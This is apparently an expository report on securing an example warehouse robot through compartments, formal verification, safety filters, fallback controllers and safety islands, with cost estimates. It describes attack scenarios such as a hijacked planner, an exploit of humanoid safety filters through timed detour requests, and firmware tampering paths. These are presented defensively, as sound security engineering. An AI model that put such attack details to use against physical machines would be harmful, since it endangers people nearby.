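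AGREE checks a system's behaviour using a contract that an engineer writes for each component. The contract states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. AGREE tries to prove that these contracts together imply the contract for the whole system. If it can't, it produces an example in which the system's guarantee fails. The team used it to verify that an aircraft would not act on a message from a ground station that lacked enough authority.

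Resolute builds a structured argument for a claim such as "the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station". One part of the argument concerns the encryption, and for another, Resolute follows the connections in the model to check that every command passes through decryption before it is executed. If an engineer later adds a connection that bypasses decryption, the argument no longer holds.

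Trusted Build generates the operating system's settings and the communication code. If the model contains no connection between two components, the generated seL4 system should have no channel between them. The team used this process to build the software for two unmanned aircraft. The team verified the code Trusted Build used for sending messages on seL4, but most of the tool had no formal proof, so an error elsewhere in it could produce a system that doesn't match the model.

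A useful contract for motor control also assumes nothing about the speeds it is ordered to drive at. If the robot's designer writes that motor control assumes orders of at most 1.5 m/s and guarantees that the wheels never go faster, AGREE could prove this, but the proof would no longer apply once an attacker took over the planner and ordered a higher speed.

These tools have since moved closer to everyday engineering. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes a successor project that verifies the model again whenever an engineer submits a change, and emails the engineer if the check fails. Another tool, HAMR, generates the seL4 compartments and their connections. The project then planned to add support for the programming language Rust and for SysMLv2, another modelling language.

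### Auditing a CHERIoT firmware image

An audit of CHERIoT firmware starts with a report that the linker writes as it combines compiled code into the finished firmware image. The report lists every compartment, along with cryptographic fingerprints of its code and everything it can reach outside itself, including functions, devices, shared data and memory quotas.

CHERIoT (2024) reports that the report for the operating system's own test suite is over 200 KiB, larger than the firmware itself. Nobody could reliably check that by eye for every release, so a tool called cheriot-audit compares the report with rules written in Rego, a language for security policies.

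Each rule can be very short. *CHERIoT Audit* (Chisnall, 2025) gives examples that allow only the encryption compartment to send data over TCP, the internet's main connection protocol, and only the clock compartment to change the shared record of the time. If the example robot's microcontroller used CHERIoT, its rules could allow only the wheel driver to access the motor controls and only the message reader to call "set speed". The maker could check these rules automatically and refuse to sign any firmware that broke them.

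An audit can catch mistakes that are hard to see in the source code. Chisnall's *CHERIoT Programmers' Guide* describes a sample program that moves access to a serial port, a simple link for text messages, into a separate compartment. The audit shows that the original compartment can still reach the port, because an error handler uses a shared debugging library to print messages that are useful during development. A robot maker could easily leave such a tool in by accident, and an audit rule would stop it from reaching customers.

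An attacker might try to hide a permission from the report. The linker writes both the report and the instructions the start-up loader follows when handing out capabilities. Chisnall explains that anything missing from the report should also be missing from those instructions, so the attacker's code would not get that access. This depends on the linker and loader working correctly.

The report shows which compartment can call a function, but not whether the function handles its input safely. In Chisnall's *Protecting supply chains with CHERI*, the rules for a network stack let only the firewall compartment use the Ethernet device directly. An attacker who took over the TCP/IP compartment could not control the firewall or exceed the memory quota, but could still alter network traffic passing through. In the robot, an audit could confirm which compartments may call "set speed", but the limits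 on speed, rate and age would be in the wheel driver's code, which the maker would have to test or verify separately.

### Filters that judge whether a command is safe

None of these checks would stop a valid order from the planner to drive at a person. To stop such an order, motor control needs a rule that takes the robot's surroundings into account. Robotics researchers use the term "safety filter" for software that applies such a rule. The filter sits between the controller and the motors, passes safe commands unchanged, and replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one.

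One common type, the control barrier function, limits how quickly a robot may approach danger. For a robot driving straight towards a stationary obstacle, the rule can be as simple as

*v* ≤ *λ*(*d* − *m*)

where *v* is the speed, *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *m* is the smallest distance the designer will accept, and *λ* sets how late the robot may brake. Suppose *m* is 0.5 metres and *λ* is 1 per second. With a person 2 metres ahead, the filter allows the full 1.5 m/s. At 1.5 metres it limits the robot to 1 m/s, at 1 metre to 0.5 m/s, and at half a metre to zero. The hijacked planner can keep asking for 1.5 m/s, but the robot will not reach the person.

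This is a strong case for adding a filter to the example robot. The filter works the same way whether a bad command comes from an attacker, a software bug or a model's misinterpretation of a request, and whether the planner is conventional software or a vision-language-action model. It can also be much smaller than the planner. It could run on the motor microcontroller or a safety controller, using a distance sensor that neither the planner nor perception can alter.

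The filter's settings can still be wrong. With *λ* at 0.2, the robot could move at only 0.3 m/s when something was 2 metres away, which would make it nearly useless in a busy aisle. With *λ* at 4, it could stay at full speed until it was 0.875 metres from a person, and would then have to slow down at 6 m/s². If it could brake at only 2 m/s², it would stop about 0.3 metres from the person, inside the half-metre margin.

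### The attack on humanoid safety filters

In October 2026, Bao, Li and colleagues showed in *Not an Accident* that an attacker can exploit such settings without hacking the robot. The attacker can be an ordinary user who makes an acceptable request at the wrong moment. In their example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to a patient when a visitor asks it to fetch a glass of water on the way. Each task is safe on its own, but the detour leaves the robot's arms in a position or moving at a speed from which the filter can't prevent a collision during the original task.

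The filters they tested measure danger with a number called the safety index, written *φ*, which is above zero when the robot is too close to an obstacle. At each step, the filter looks for the command closest to the controller's request that also makes *φ* change at a required rate. This can fail in two ways:

- **The required rate is too low.** The filter starts to turn the arm away, but the arm is moving so fast that it hits the obstacle first.
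- **The required rate is too high.** No command within the motors' limits can meet it, so the calculation has no solution. Some filters relax the requirement in this case, which gives them an answer but weakens the protection.

In one test, the researchers gradually raised the required rate. The attack stopped working, then worked again once the motors could no longer deliver what the filter required. Only a narrow range of settings was safe, and that range changes with the task and the obstacle's position.

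Bao and colleagues tested seven filters in simulation and found a working attack against each. They then repeated one randomly chosen attack per filter on a Unitree G1, and all seven filters failed again. The robot tests used only the G1's upper body and a stationary obstacle, partly because a collision could ruin a $50,000 machine.

They also built a tool called SIREN that searches for harmful detours. In situations they already knew to be vulnerable, 65.5% of the detours it tried caused a failure, compared with 35.2% for random guesses. That is 3,277 successful attacks against 1,760, or 1.86 times as many, although they report three times as many in the paper's abstract. A search took about an hour on average. The failures included the robot getting stuck as well as collisions.

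The success of random guessing is worrying, but these percentages don't show how often a working robot would be vulnerable. Bao and colleagues say they can't estimate that, and that many situations allow no attack. They also assume the attacker knows the filter's exact settings, the obstacles' positions and the robot's next task. An attacker could learn the settings by buying and studying the same model, but would find it harder to predict a busy robot's schedule. The study also left out errors in perception and navigation, which could make a planned attack fail.

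A boundary policy could make the attack harder. The researchers suggest not letting new requests interrupt tasks that are already scheduled, though this would make the robot less flexible. They also consider a monitor that halts the robot on collision, but a humanoid that stops suddenly may fall over. Neither measure fixes the underlying weakness that these filters plan only one step at a time. A filter that planned further ahead could keep the robot out of positions that have no safe way out, but guaranteeing that it always finds a way out remains an open research problem.

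The example warehouse robot is much easier to protect than a humanoid. Bao and colleagues point out that a few numbers, such as distance and speed, often describe a vehicle's approach to a stationary obstacle, while a humanoid's state includes the position and sometimes the speed of every joint. The warehouse robot has 15 possible speeds and 500 possible distances (up to 5 metres in 1-centimetre steps), so its designer could test the filter on all 7,500 combinations.

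## Keeping the machine safe when a compartment fails

A boundary can contain an attack and still cause an accident. If the example robot's perception compartment traps while the robot is moving, the attacker may get no further, but the robot can no longer perceive its surroundings. *Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) points out that many defences against memory attacks respond by ending the program or halting the machine, which can make a vehicle crash. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, but a drone that stops its motors falls about 20 metres in two seconds. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the machine will do when each compartment fails.

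### How far the example robot travels before it stops

The boundary policy tells motor control to stop the wheels if valid orders from the planner stop arriving. One late order may only mean that the chip is busy, so suppose motor control waits until it has missed three. At 20 orders a second, that takes 150 milliseconds, and at full speed the robot covers

1.5 × 0.15 = 0.225 metres

It then brakes at 2 m/s². The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

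1.5² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.5625 metres

In total, the robot travels about 0.79 metres and comes to rest 0.9 seconds after the orders stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s would cover 1.35 metres in that time, so the two would have to start more than 2.1 metres apart to avoid meeting while the robot was still moving.

Suppose the planner takes two seconds to restart and the robot keeps its speed while it waits. The robot travels 3 metres with nothing steering it, almost four times the stopping distance, and still needs 0.56 metres to brake if the restarted planner finds something in the way. It is much safer for the robot to brake immediately, while the planner restarts. It will then have been standing still for 1.1 seconds when the planner is running again.

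Motor control can detect when the planner stops sending orders, but not when perception stops sending floor maps. The planner could keep sending orders on time based on the last map it received, so it needs its own time limit. Maps arrive 30 times a second, so three missing maps take 100 milliseconds. The planner's next order is to brake and follows within 50 milliseconds, so the stopping distance is the same as before.

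Neither time limit helps if a hijacked perception stack keeps sending false maps on time.

### Choosing a response

| Response | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the compartment | The machine can manage without it for a while, or has already stopped | The flaw is still there |
| Switch to a simpler controller | The machine must keep moving to stay safe, like a drone that has to land | Developers must write and test a second controller |
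| Substitute an approximation | The compartment turns a few numbers into a few others | Errors can build up over a journey |
| Slow down | Some reliable sensing remains | The machine still needs something to steer by |
| Stop | A slow, stable machine on level ground | An attacker may be able to choose where and when it stops |

Most machines need several of these responses. If the example robot's voice assistant crashes, the robot can restart it and keep driving. If one of its two cameras fails, the robot could slow to 0.5 m/s, where it would stop within 14 centimetres with the same delay and braking. If perception fails completely, the robot should stop.

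Stopping is a poor choice for a car in the fast lane of a motorway. The car would be safer with a simple controller that could bring it to the hard shoulder. A humanoid robot's balance software has to keep running even after the rest of its software has failed.

The software that chooses the response has to run outside the failed compartment, or the attacker could switch it off. This software also needs testing like any other function. To measure how well a robot recovers, Feng and colleagues propose deliberately causing faults and recording how often the fallback works and how long it takes.

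### Why a restart invites the same attack

A restart removes an attacker's code from a compartment's memory, as long as the attacker has not also changed the stored software. However, the restarted program has the same flaw. Salehi and Pattabiraman make this objection to micro-rebooting, which restarts only the affected part of a system. An attacker who keeps resending the harmful message can keep the compartment from working, as with CHERIoT's restarts. Restarts also help attackers whose method works only some of the time, because each restart gives them another try.

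The robot can make this harder by discarding the message that caused the crash and restarting without the feature that processed it. For example, if a floor map crashed the parser, the robot could go back to the previous map. It also needs a limit on restarts, such as three in ten minutes, after which it stays still until someone inspects it. An attacker can then immobilise the robot with three messages, but that is usually better than letting it drive while its software keeps failing.

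Running a second copy of the same program helps if a processor breaks, but a message that defeats one copy will probably defeat the other. Two independently written programs are less likely to share a flaw, but the maker has to pay for both and the robot needs enough computing power to run them.

### Simpler controllers and default values

In the Simplex architecture, developers write a second, simpler controller by hand, and the system switches to that controller when it detects a fault. The example robot's normal planner handles delivery jobs, traffic and route changes. Its backup might only follow the current aisle at 0.3 m/s to the nearest free space, using a distance sensor. The backup needs its own compartment and should share as little code as possible with the planner, so that one flaw does not disable both.

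Gecko applies the same idea to compartments inside a vehicle's firmware. Developers can write a replacement for each compartment, or Gecko can return default values it recorded at startup. The automatic method saves a lot of work, but old values can be dangerous in a moving machine. When Salehi and Pattabiraman tested it on simulated vehicles, some unexpectedly climbed before landing and others froze in place. The recorded velocity included vertical movement from the start of the mission, which no longer matched the vehicle's motion.

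### Chameleon's learned substitutes

Chameleon, which Salehi and Pattabiraman developed at the University of British Columbia, replaces a compromised compartment with a neural network that imitates it. Preparation takes place before the vehicle goes into service:

1. A compiler divides the firmware into compartments by task, such as updating the altitude. The vehicles in the study had between 12 and 26.
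2. An analysis program identifies the values that enter and leave each compartment.
3. The vehicle carries out more than 100 missions while the firmware records those values ten times a second, along with the vehicle's position, speed and other measurements.
4. A neural network for each compartment learns to predict its next outputs from the recent inputs.

While the vehicle is running, a monitor checks for forbidden jumps between pieces of code and forbidden writes to memory. If it detects one, it disables the compartment responsible and sends that compartment's inputs to the neural network instead.

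The substitute is unlikely to have the flaw that let the attacker in. In a buffer overflow, the attacker typically sends more data than the program has room for. The neural network takes a fixed quantity of numbers, so the attacker can't choose the input's length. The library that runs the network could have its own flaws, but the attacker would need to find one.

Salehi and Pattabiraman used four simulated vehicles and three real ones (a ground rover and two drones). All seven ran ArduPilot or PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. For the attack tests, the researchers added a buffer overflow to a function that processes user input, then exploited it during five simulated missions. They counted a mission as recovered if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination.

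| Response to the attack | Missions recovered | Average distance from destination |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 5 of 5 | 7.8 m |
| Gecko's default values | 0 of 5 | 48.2 m |
| No protection | 0 of 5 | 271 m |

The comparison with Gecko covers only its default values, because the public version didn't include hand-written replacements. A good hand-written controller might have done much better. The researchers also had to rebuild parts of Gecko from its published description.

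Chameleon used an average of 8.5% more processor time on the real vehicles and took up about 9% of their onboard memory with one substitute active, but the vehicles still met their deadlines. For safety reasons, the researchers didn't test recovery from an attack on a real vehicle. On the rover, they tested only the attack itself, which could let an intruder disarm the motors.

The 10-metre threshold makes sense for a drone that navigates by satellite outdoors, where the positions of the vehicle and its destination may each be off by 5 metres. In a warehouse, a robot that finished 7.8 metres from its destination could be in the wrong aisle or up against a shelf. The threshold also applies only to the end of the journey, so a vehicle could pass after nearly hitting something on the way. In one of the hardest missions, a substitute's speed predictions were off by an average of 0.58 m/s. That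 is small for an aircraft flying at up to 30 m/s but more than a third of the example robot's top speed. A network trained on a slower machine might make smaller errors.

The Chameleon study supports using learned substitutes for steering or altitude control, but not for a perception stack. The compartments it tested had an average of 17 to 36 inputs, depending on the firmware, while one image from the example robot's camera contains more than six million values.

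The method depends on detecting the attack. A false alarm does little harm, since vehicles that switched to a substitute when not under attack finished an average of 5.4 metres from their destinations. If the monitor misses an attack, though, the compromised compartment keeps running. The study excluded false sensor signals, attackers with root access and attacks that change data without redirecting the program. Even after a successful switch, an attacker may be able to degrade the substitute's outputs by continuing to send bad inputs.

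### Independent safety controllers and safety islands

A safety controller can stop the machine even if the AI computer has not detected a problem. Suppose the example robot has a safety controller with its own laser scanner and a switch that cuts power to the wheels. The brakes engage when the power goes off. An attacker takes over perception and hides a person from the planner, which keeps sending full-speed commands on time. The scanner takes 20 readings a second, so the controller detects the person within 50 milliseconds of them coming into range. The robot travels 0.075 metres in that time and another 0.5625 metres while braking, so it needs about 0.64 metres to stop. To leave half a metre between the robot and the person, the controller has to act when they are at least 1.14 metres apart.

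This works only if the AI computer cannot overrule the controller. The AI computer may ask for a stop, but it should not be able to cancel one, change the minimum distance or replace the controller's software. The controller also needs to be simple enough for its developers to test thoroughly, which is a good reason to keep language models and network services off it.

A safety island is a similar computer built into a larger chip. It needs less space and wiring than a separate computer and can monitor the whole chip for faults. But damage to the chip could affect both the island and the AI processors, and the two may share memory or start-up software. Some designs therefore add a microcontroller outside the chip to monitor both.

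### IGX Thor, Halos and the humanoid Digit

In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics, which combines IGX Thor's safety island and separate safety microcontroller with safety software. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to adopt it. Agility is building IGX Thor and Halos Core, the software's basic layer, into Digit's system for detecting people. Agility's customers include Amazon and Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada.

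The announcement describes work in progress, so it does not show how well the system protects people around Digit. Agility and NVIDIA planned to check the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity in NVIDIA's inspection laboratory before an outside body certified the robot. Halos Core for IGX was in early access, and the certification company TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the platform.

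Circuits that monitor voltage, temperature, clocks and memory report faults to the island, and software on the main processors can report errors too. NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components* says that on the previous generation, IGX Orin, the island then signals a critical fault to the safety microcontroller over a dedicated wire, and the microcontroller reads the details through another connection and selects a response. On the IGX Thor developer kits, the microcontroller can reset the system or turn it off, according to NVIDIA's *SMCU NFW*. Turning off a computer does not necessarily stop a motor, so a robot maker still has to connect the microcontroller's response to the brakes, or to a controller that can keep a humanoid upright.

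Halos Core comes in two versions. One runs Linux on the main processors. The other adds a hypervisor, which runs AI software in a Linux virtual machine and safety-critical functions in a separate QNX one. The second version protects better against attackers, who would need to escape the hypervisor as well as gain root in Linux.

### What NVIDIA documents about faults and about attackers

NVIDIA gives much more detail about accidental faults than about attacks. According to its technical introduction to Halos, the chip has more than 22,000 safety mechanisms. The NVIDIA safety brief rates the chip's handling of random hardware failures at ASIL B and describes it as compatible with SIL 2 on the equivalent industrial scale, which runs from 1 to 4. The island reaches SIL 3. These ratings cover broken hardware and mistakes in development, not resistance to an attacker who already controls Linux.

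NVIDIA documents some defences against attackers. Sensors can authenticate themselves and encrypt their data, and the chip's start-up software checks firmware before running it. NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Boot Flow* describes the sequence. Firewalls separate the island from the rest of the chip, although NVIDIA presents them mainly as protection against interference. An application note on using IGX in safety systems is available only under a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't check whether it covers attacks in more depth.

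The public manuals show several places where the island or the microcontroller depends on something else. Some of these manuals describe Orin or the car version of Thor, so a robot maker would have to confirm the details for its own board.

**Power and clocks.** The island has separate clocks, which should keep it running if a clock fails elsewhere on the chip. On Orin, it has its own crystal, according to NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*. Its power rail is also separate. But everything in a robot draws on the same battery, and on IGX Orin the safety microcontroller directly controls the main chip's power, according to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*. An attacker who took over that microcontroller could probably turn off the island too.

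**Memory.** The island has its own memory, but on the car version of Thor it exchanges messages with the main processors through a 16-megabyte area of main memory, according to NVIDIA's *FSI-CCPLEX Communication*. An attacker who controls the software on the main processors could put false messages there, so the island has to copy and check each one. On Orin, the island could also keep some of its code and data in main memory, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. The firewalls then have to block the main processors from those areas.

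Orin's island has no permanent storage, so the main chip's bootloader loads the island's software every time the machine starts. An attacker who could alter the bootloader might change that software before it ran. Secure boot is the main protection, but robot makers have to turn it on by permanently storing a fingerprint of their public key in the chip, as NVIDIA's *Step-by-Step for Enabling Secure Boot* explains. NIST's *CVE-2026-24154* (2026) records a flaw in the start-up of NVIDIA's Linux software for robot computers, including Thor models. Exploiting the flaw required physical access, and it is not evidence that an attacker could reach the island.

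On the full-size IGX Thor developer kit, one web page can update both the safety microcontroller and the main chip's boot firmware, according to NVIDIA's *Installing Software on IGX Thor Developer Kit*. A third computer, the board management controller, runs that page. Anyone who took over this controller might be able to change the software on both the main chip and the microcontroller that monitors it, unless each rejects firmware without a valid signature. The kit also comes with a published default password, which would be a serious weakness if a maker left it in a finished robot.

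A maker that buys only the IGX Thor module gets the island but has to supply its own safety microcontroller. It could choose one that accepts updates only through a cable, while the robot is stationary and its motors are disconnected. Updating a large fleet would take longer, but an attacker who had taken over the AI computer could not use the robot's network connection to replace the software that stops the robot.

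## Working out what compartments cost

Compartments use processor time whenever software crosses a boundary, and they also take up memory, chip area and engineers' time. In the example robot, switching between compartments is one of the smallest overheads, far smaller than copying images or restructuring old software.

### How long a crossing takes

Engineers usually measure how long a crossing takes in processor cycles. seL4's *Performance*, which the project generated on 1 December 2026, lists an average of 419 cycles for a program to call a service in another process on NVIDIA's Jetson TX1, and 431 for the reply. The round trip takes 850 cycles, or 0.45 microseconds (µs) at 1.9 GHz. Turning on seL4's processor-time budgets raises the total to 884 cycles. These are the project's own figures, and it acknowledges that independent comparisons are scarce.

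The table lists them alongside measurements from three research projects. Almatary compared an MPU with CHERI on one experimental processor, Amar and colleagues timed CHERIoT, and *Software Compartmentalization Trade-Offs with Hardware Capabilities* (2023) covers Arm's Morello board.

| Crossing | Hardware and year | Cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, call and reply between processes | Jetson TX1 at 1.9 GHz, 2026 | 850 | 0.45 µs |
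| seL4, call and reply between processes | SiFive RISC-V board at 1.5 GHz, 2026 | 1,511 | 1.0 µs |
| CHERI, one switch | Morello, 2023 | Under 400 to 1,000 | Under 1 µs |
| CHERI with CompartOS, one call | RISC-V on an FPGA at 100 MHz, 2022 | 212 | 2.1 µs |
| MPU, one call | RISC-V on an FPGA at 100 MHz, 2022 | 754 to 1,151 | 7.5 to 11.5 µs |
| CHERIoT, one call | FPGA at 33 MHz, 2025 | 209 to 1,284 | 6.3 to 39 µs |

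FPGAs run slowly, so cycle counts measured on them are a better guide than times. The lower MPU figure is for the actual processor, whose MPU has 16 address ranges. The higher one is for a hypothetical MPU with enough ranges to protect as many separate resources as CHERI did. CHERIoT's calls take longer when the compartments use more stack, because the switcher has to erase it.

The number of crossings between compartments often matters more than how long each one takes. On Morello, isolating two rarely used functions of an encryption library slowed the test program by 0.144%, while isolating the function that does the encryption slowed it by 12.2%. Almatary found a similar effect with messages. Sending 4,096 bytes in 2-byte pieces took 70% longer with an MPU than with no protection, while sending them all at once took 11% longer.

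seL4's published list leaves out switches between virtual machines. seL4's benchmark suite does include a test of virtual processors on 64-bit Arm, which a robot maker could run on its own board.

### Average times and worst cases

A robot's designer needs to know the longest delay as well as the average. The seL4 benchmark measures calls with a hot cache, meaning the code and data are already in the processor's fast memory. A call will probably take longer just after a neural network has filled that memory with its own data. According to *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts*, researchers at UNSW Sydney are still re-establishing the kernel's worst-case timing analysis for the 64-bit RISC-V version with time budgets.

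Waiting for a shared resource can take much longer than crossing between compartments. Ferraro, Bastoni and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Security on the Edge*, put network software and the applications using it in separate CHERI compartments on Morello. The boundary added about 0.2 µs to each call with one application, but about 19 µs with two, because they had to wait for the same lock. The network card still reached its full speed, but when both applications were sending, one got 531 megabits a second and the other 410.

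Ferraro and colleagues also discarded about 10% of their timings as outliers. The remaining timings give a fair picture of the typical overhead, but the discarded ones may include the delays that a robot has to plan for.

The example robot's motor software must run every millisecond. On the 33 MHz CHERIoT processor, an interrupt took 31 µs on average to reach the software waiting for it, about 3% of that millisecond. Ten of the slowest compartment calls in the table would add 390 µs, so the designer should keep most of the wheel-control loop inside one compartment.

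### The example robot's time budget

Each of the robot's camera images takes up 6.2 megabytes. If the robot's main chip copies memory at 10 gigabytes a second, copying one image takes 0.62 milliseconds, or 1.9% of the 33.3 milliseconds between images.

| Work done each second | Processor time | Share of one core |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crossings at 1 µs each | 1 ms | 0.1% |
| Copying 30 floor maps of 40,000 bytes | 0.12 ms | 0.012% |
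| Copying one camera's 30 images once | 18.7 ms | 1.9% |
| Copying two cameras' images three times | 112 ms | 11.2% |

Copying one camera's images once therefore takes nearly 19 times as long as a thousand crossings, and the robot probably needs fewer than a thousand. Copying can also slow other programs by using memory bandwidth and pushing their data out of the cache.

Switching between compartments takes a lot of processor time only if the designer puts a boundary inside a loop that runs very often. If perception code called another compartment once for every pixel, one camera would cause 62 million calls a second. At 1 µs each, those calls would fully occupy 62 processor cores.

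### Copying memory or sharing it

Two compartments can avoid copying an image by sharing the memory that holds it, but then the sender can change the data after the receiver has checked it.

The robot can combine the two methods. The camera software shares the pixels, which perception can read but not change, and perception copies the few bytes that give the image's size, format and time. If a hijacked camera driver alters a pixel while perception is reading the image, perception may misread the scene, just as it could if the driver sent a false image, but its code won't use that pixel as a length or an address.

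Compressed images need more care, because numbers inside the file determine how much memory the decoder reads or writes. Perception should copy the whole file before decoding it. The file is much smaller than the decoded image, so copying it takes little time.

The kernel can also transfer the memory to the receiver, removing the sender's access to the pages before the receiver starts to check them. This avoids copying, but the kernel has to change the page-table entries and clear any cached translations. For small messages, that can easily take longer than copying.

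### Memory, chip area and processor speed

Each extra CHERIoT compartment uses at least 83 bytes of memory, compared with 164 for a process in Tock, another operating system for small chips. A virtual machine needs much more, since it usually contains a whole operating system.

Almatary measured how much logic each kind of protection added to the same RISC-V processor on an FPGA. An MPU with 16 ranges added 7.6%, an MMU and MPU together added 8.8%, and CHERI added 10.4%. CHERI also raised estimated idle power by 13.5%, compared with 0.47% for the MPU. Almatary cautions that nobody had carefully optimised the CHERI design and that the power drawn while running depends on the software.

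CHERIoT's designers gave up some speed to keep the chip small. Their processor is about 4.5% larger than one with a 16-range MPU. It ran CoreMark, a standard processor test, 20.65% slower than a similar core without CHERI. Part of the slowdown comes from a narrow memory connection that needs two reads to load one capability, so a larger design could recover some of the speed.

### Porting software and splitting it up

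Making a program run on new hardware is usually much easier than dividing it into compartments. Almatary had to change 160 of the 387 lines in a small test program to separate it with an MPU, even though the program already consisted of tasks. CompartOS needed no changes to the source code. In larger programs, one part often reads another's variables directly, and developers have to replace each of those reads with a message or deliberately shared memory.

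Amar and colleagues ported several existing programs to CHERIoT:

| Program | Existing code | Code written or changed |
|---|---|---|
| FreeRTOS network software | About 25,000 lines | 1,700 lines |
| BearSSL encryption library | About 30,000 lines | 624 lines |
| Reference software for a security chip | 60,000 lines | Under 10 lines, plus one annotation |

The first two ran unmodified, and most of the new code was a protective layer that let them handle hostile callers and recover from faults. The largest program needed the least work because its developers had already assumed its callers might be hostile. A program's length is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to isolate it.

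Tools can do some of the splitting, but Lefeuvre and colleagues found that more automation generally means weaker security, because a tool has less information than a developer about what the software is for. Amar and colleagues give the example of the tampered compression library in the 2024 attack on OpenSSH. A fully automatic tool bases a program's permissions on its source code, so if the tampered library accesses the encryption library's memory, the tool will allow it.

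### The British defence evaluation of CHERI

The best evidence on the effort of adopting CHERI comes from a 12-month trial by Dstl, the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) describes how 15 teams from companies and universities moved software of their choice to Morello boards, including drone flight control, vehicle monitoring and a smart camera. Each team wrote a report, and Faily sorted passages from these into themes until further reports added nothing new.

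The teams met six kinds of obstacle:

| Obstacle | Example |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | Nobody had moved the Python packages NumPy and SciPy to CheriBSD |
| Scarce knowledge | Teams lacked good guidance on compartments and had no agreed definition of them |
| Missing tools | The debugger did not link crashes inside compartments to the source code |
| Performance | A widely used communication framework lost 35% of its throughput at times |
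| Unstable platform | Some boards reset or behaved unpredictably |
| Old assumptions in code | A build tool worked out the processor type from the size of a pointer, which CHERI doubles |

Some machine-learning programs also ran more slowly, but the teams could not tell whether CHERI or the experimental board was the cause. Debugging was laborious. One team had to adjust each crash address by hand and search the compiled program for the faulty function. In the end, it relied on printing messages.

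CHERI's tools caught memory errors that ordinary tools missed, and the quality of the code generally improved. One team had to change only 39 lines of its 216,650-line library and add ten to set up the build. These totals understate the work, because finding the lines to change sometimes took a long time.

Faily also finds that, by default, CHERI appears to address only two of the ten most important types of software weakness. That is compatible with the estimate that CHERI would stop 67% of past Microsoft vulnerabilities, since a few types can account for most individual flaws. Preventing one important type, the use of memory after a program has released it, requires extra protection that CHERIoT includes but Morello's software did not apply by default.

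The study gives better evidence about effort than about security, because the teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and did little testing against attacks. Only one team had extensive CHERI experience. Faily alone sorted the teams' reports, which remain unpublished for commercial reasons. A robot maker starting in late 2026 would have more mature tools, but would still have to decide where to put the compartments.

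### Certifying the machine again after an update

Separation can reduce the cost of updates if a safety assessor accepts it. The example robot's maker updates the assistant 26 times a year, the network software 12 times, perception four times and the planner twice. Without compartments, any of these 44 updates might disturb safety functions. If the assessor agrees that the assistant and network software cannot affect those functions, only the six updates to perception and the planner may need a full safety review each year.

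The industrial company ABB is evaluating this approach on seL4 for control systems in energy and transport. According to the seL4 summit abstracts, Philipp Scholl of ABB presented a way to update ordinary software without breaking the assumptions behind the certified functions. The abstracts give no figures for the savings.

Compartments can also add to the certification work. Faily notes that much of CHERI's open-source software lacks the requirements, design records and test plans that the aviation standard DO-178C calls for. Kernels verified by mathematical proof have had a similar problem, because they might still need weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. June Andronick of Proofcraft proposed adding formal verification to the operating-system standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The drafters have accepted all three of Andronick's contributions, but the standard is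 still in preparation.

### What it costs to verify a kernel

Heiser puts the original proof of the seL4 kernel at 11 person-years. *AI could make formal verification economically viable* (2025) gives 20, including work on proof tools and libraries. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost between $2.2 million and $4 million for fewer than 9,000 lines of C. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) points out that the work continues after the first proof, because changes to the kernel create new things to prove.

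AI has now greatly reduced the human effort needed for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including the time to build their proof framework, or less than one person-year even if both researchers worked every day.

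The xv6 proof covers several things that seL4's proofs leave out or assume, including multiple cores, start-up code and a disk controller that uses DMA. It applies to the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6. In one, the kernel failed to clear old instructions from a processor's cache, so a new program could have run code left behind by another.

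The agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of proof, or 190 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 per line for seL4. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to read the proof, but people do have to check that the theorem is the one they want proved and that the model of the hardware is right. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

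The result does not make xv6 a replacement for seL4 in a robot. The proof does not rule out data leaks between processes or guarantee that every process keeps making progress. It also gives no time limits, which a motor controller needs.

Other work from 2026 suggests that the savings vary:

- *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports that an AI-guided system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark.
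- *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes a 1,938-line proof that cost $139 in model use but still needed human review.
- *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at an earlier AI system's average of $12.60 per problem.

The last figure is a projection from benchmark prices. The xv6 proof is better evidence of what a small team can now do because it has been completed. A robot maker would rarely need to verify a kernel from scratch. It could use seL4 and put the effort into verifying its own critical code, such as the few hundred lines that check commands to the wheels.

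### A second chip or a partition

A separate chip costs more to build than a partition, but its protection does not depend on a shared kernel, memory or cache. The extra cost depends on what the chip has to do. Amar and colleagues put the price of a basic microcontroller at under $1, while a second computer for perception might cost hundreds of dollars.

The figures below are assumptions for the example robot, which has a 1,000 watt-hour battery and works ten-hour shifts.

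| | Extra microcontroller | Extra perception computer |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the part | $1 | $500 |
| Weight | 5 grams | 300 grams |
| Power | 0.1 watts | 20 watts |
| Battery used per shift | 0.1% | 20% |

Wiring, assembly and testing add to both prices. Each chip also needs its own software updates, and a broken connection between chips can stop the robot.

The small cost is easy to justify for motor control or a safety controller. A partition is usually the better choice for perception, unless the maker cannot trust any kernel or hypervisor available for the main chip.

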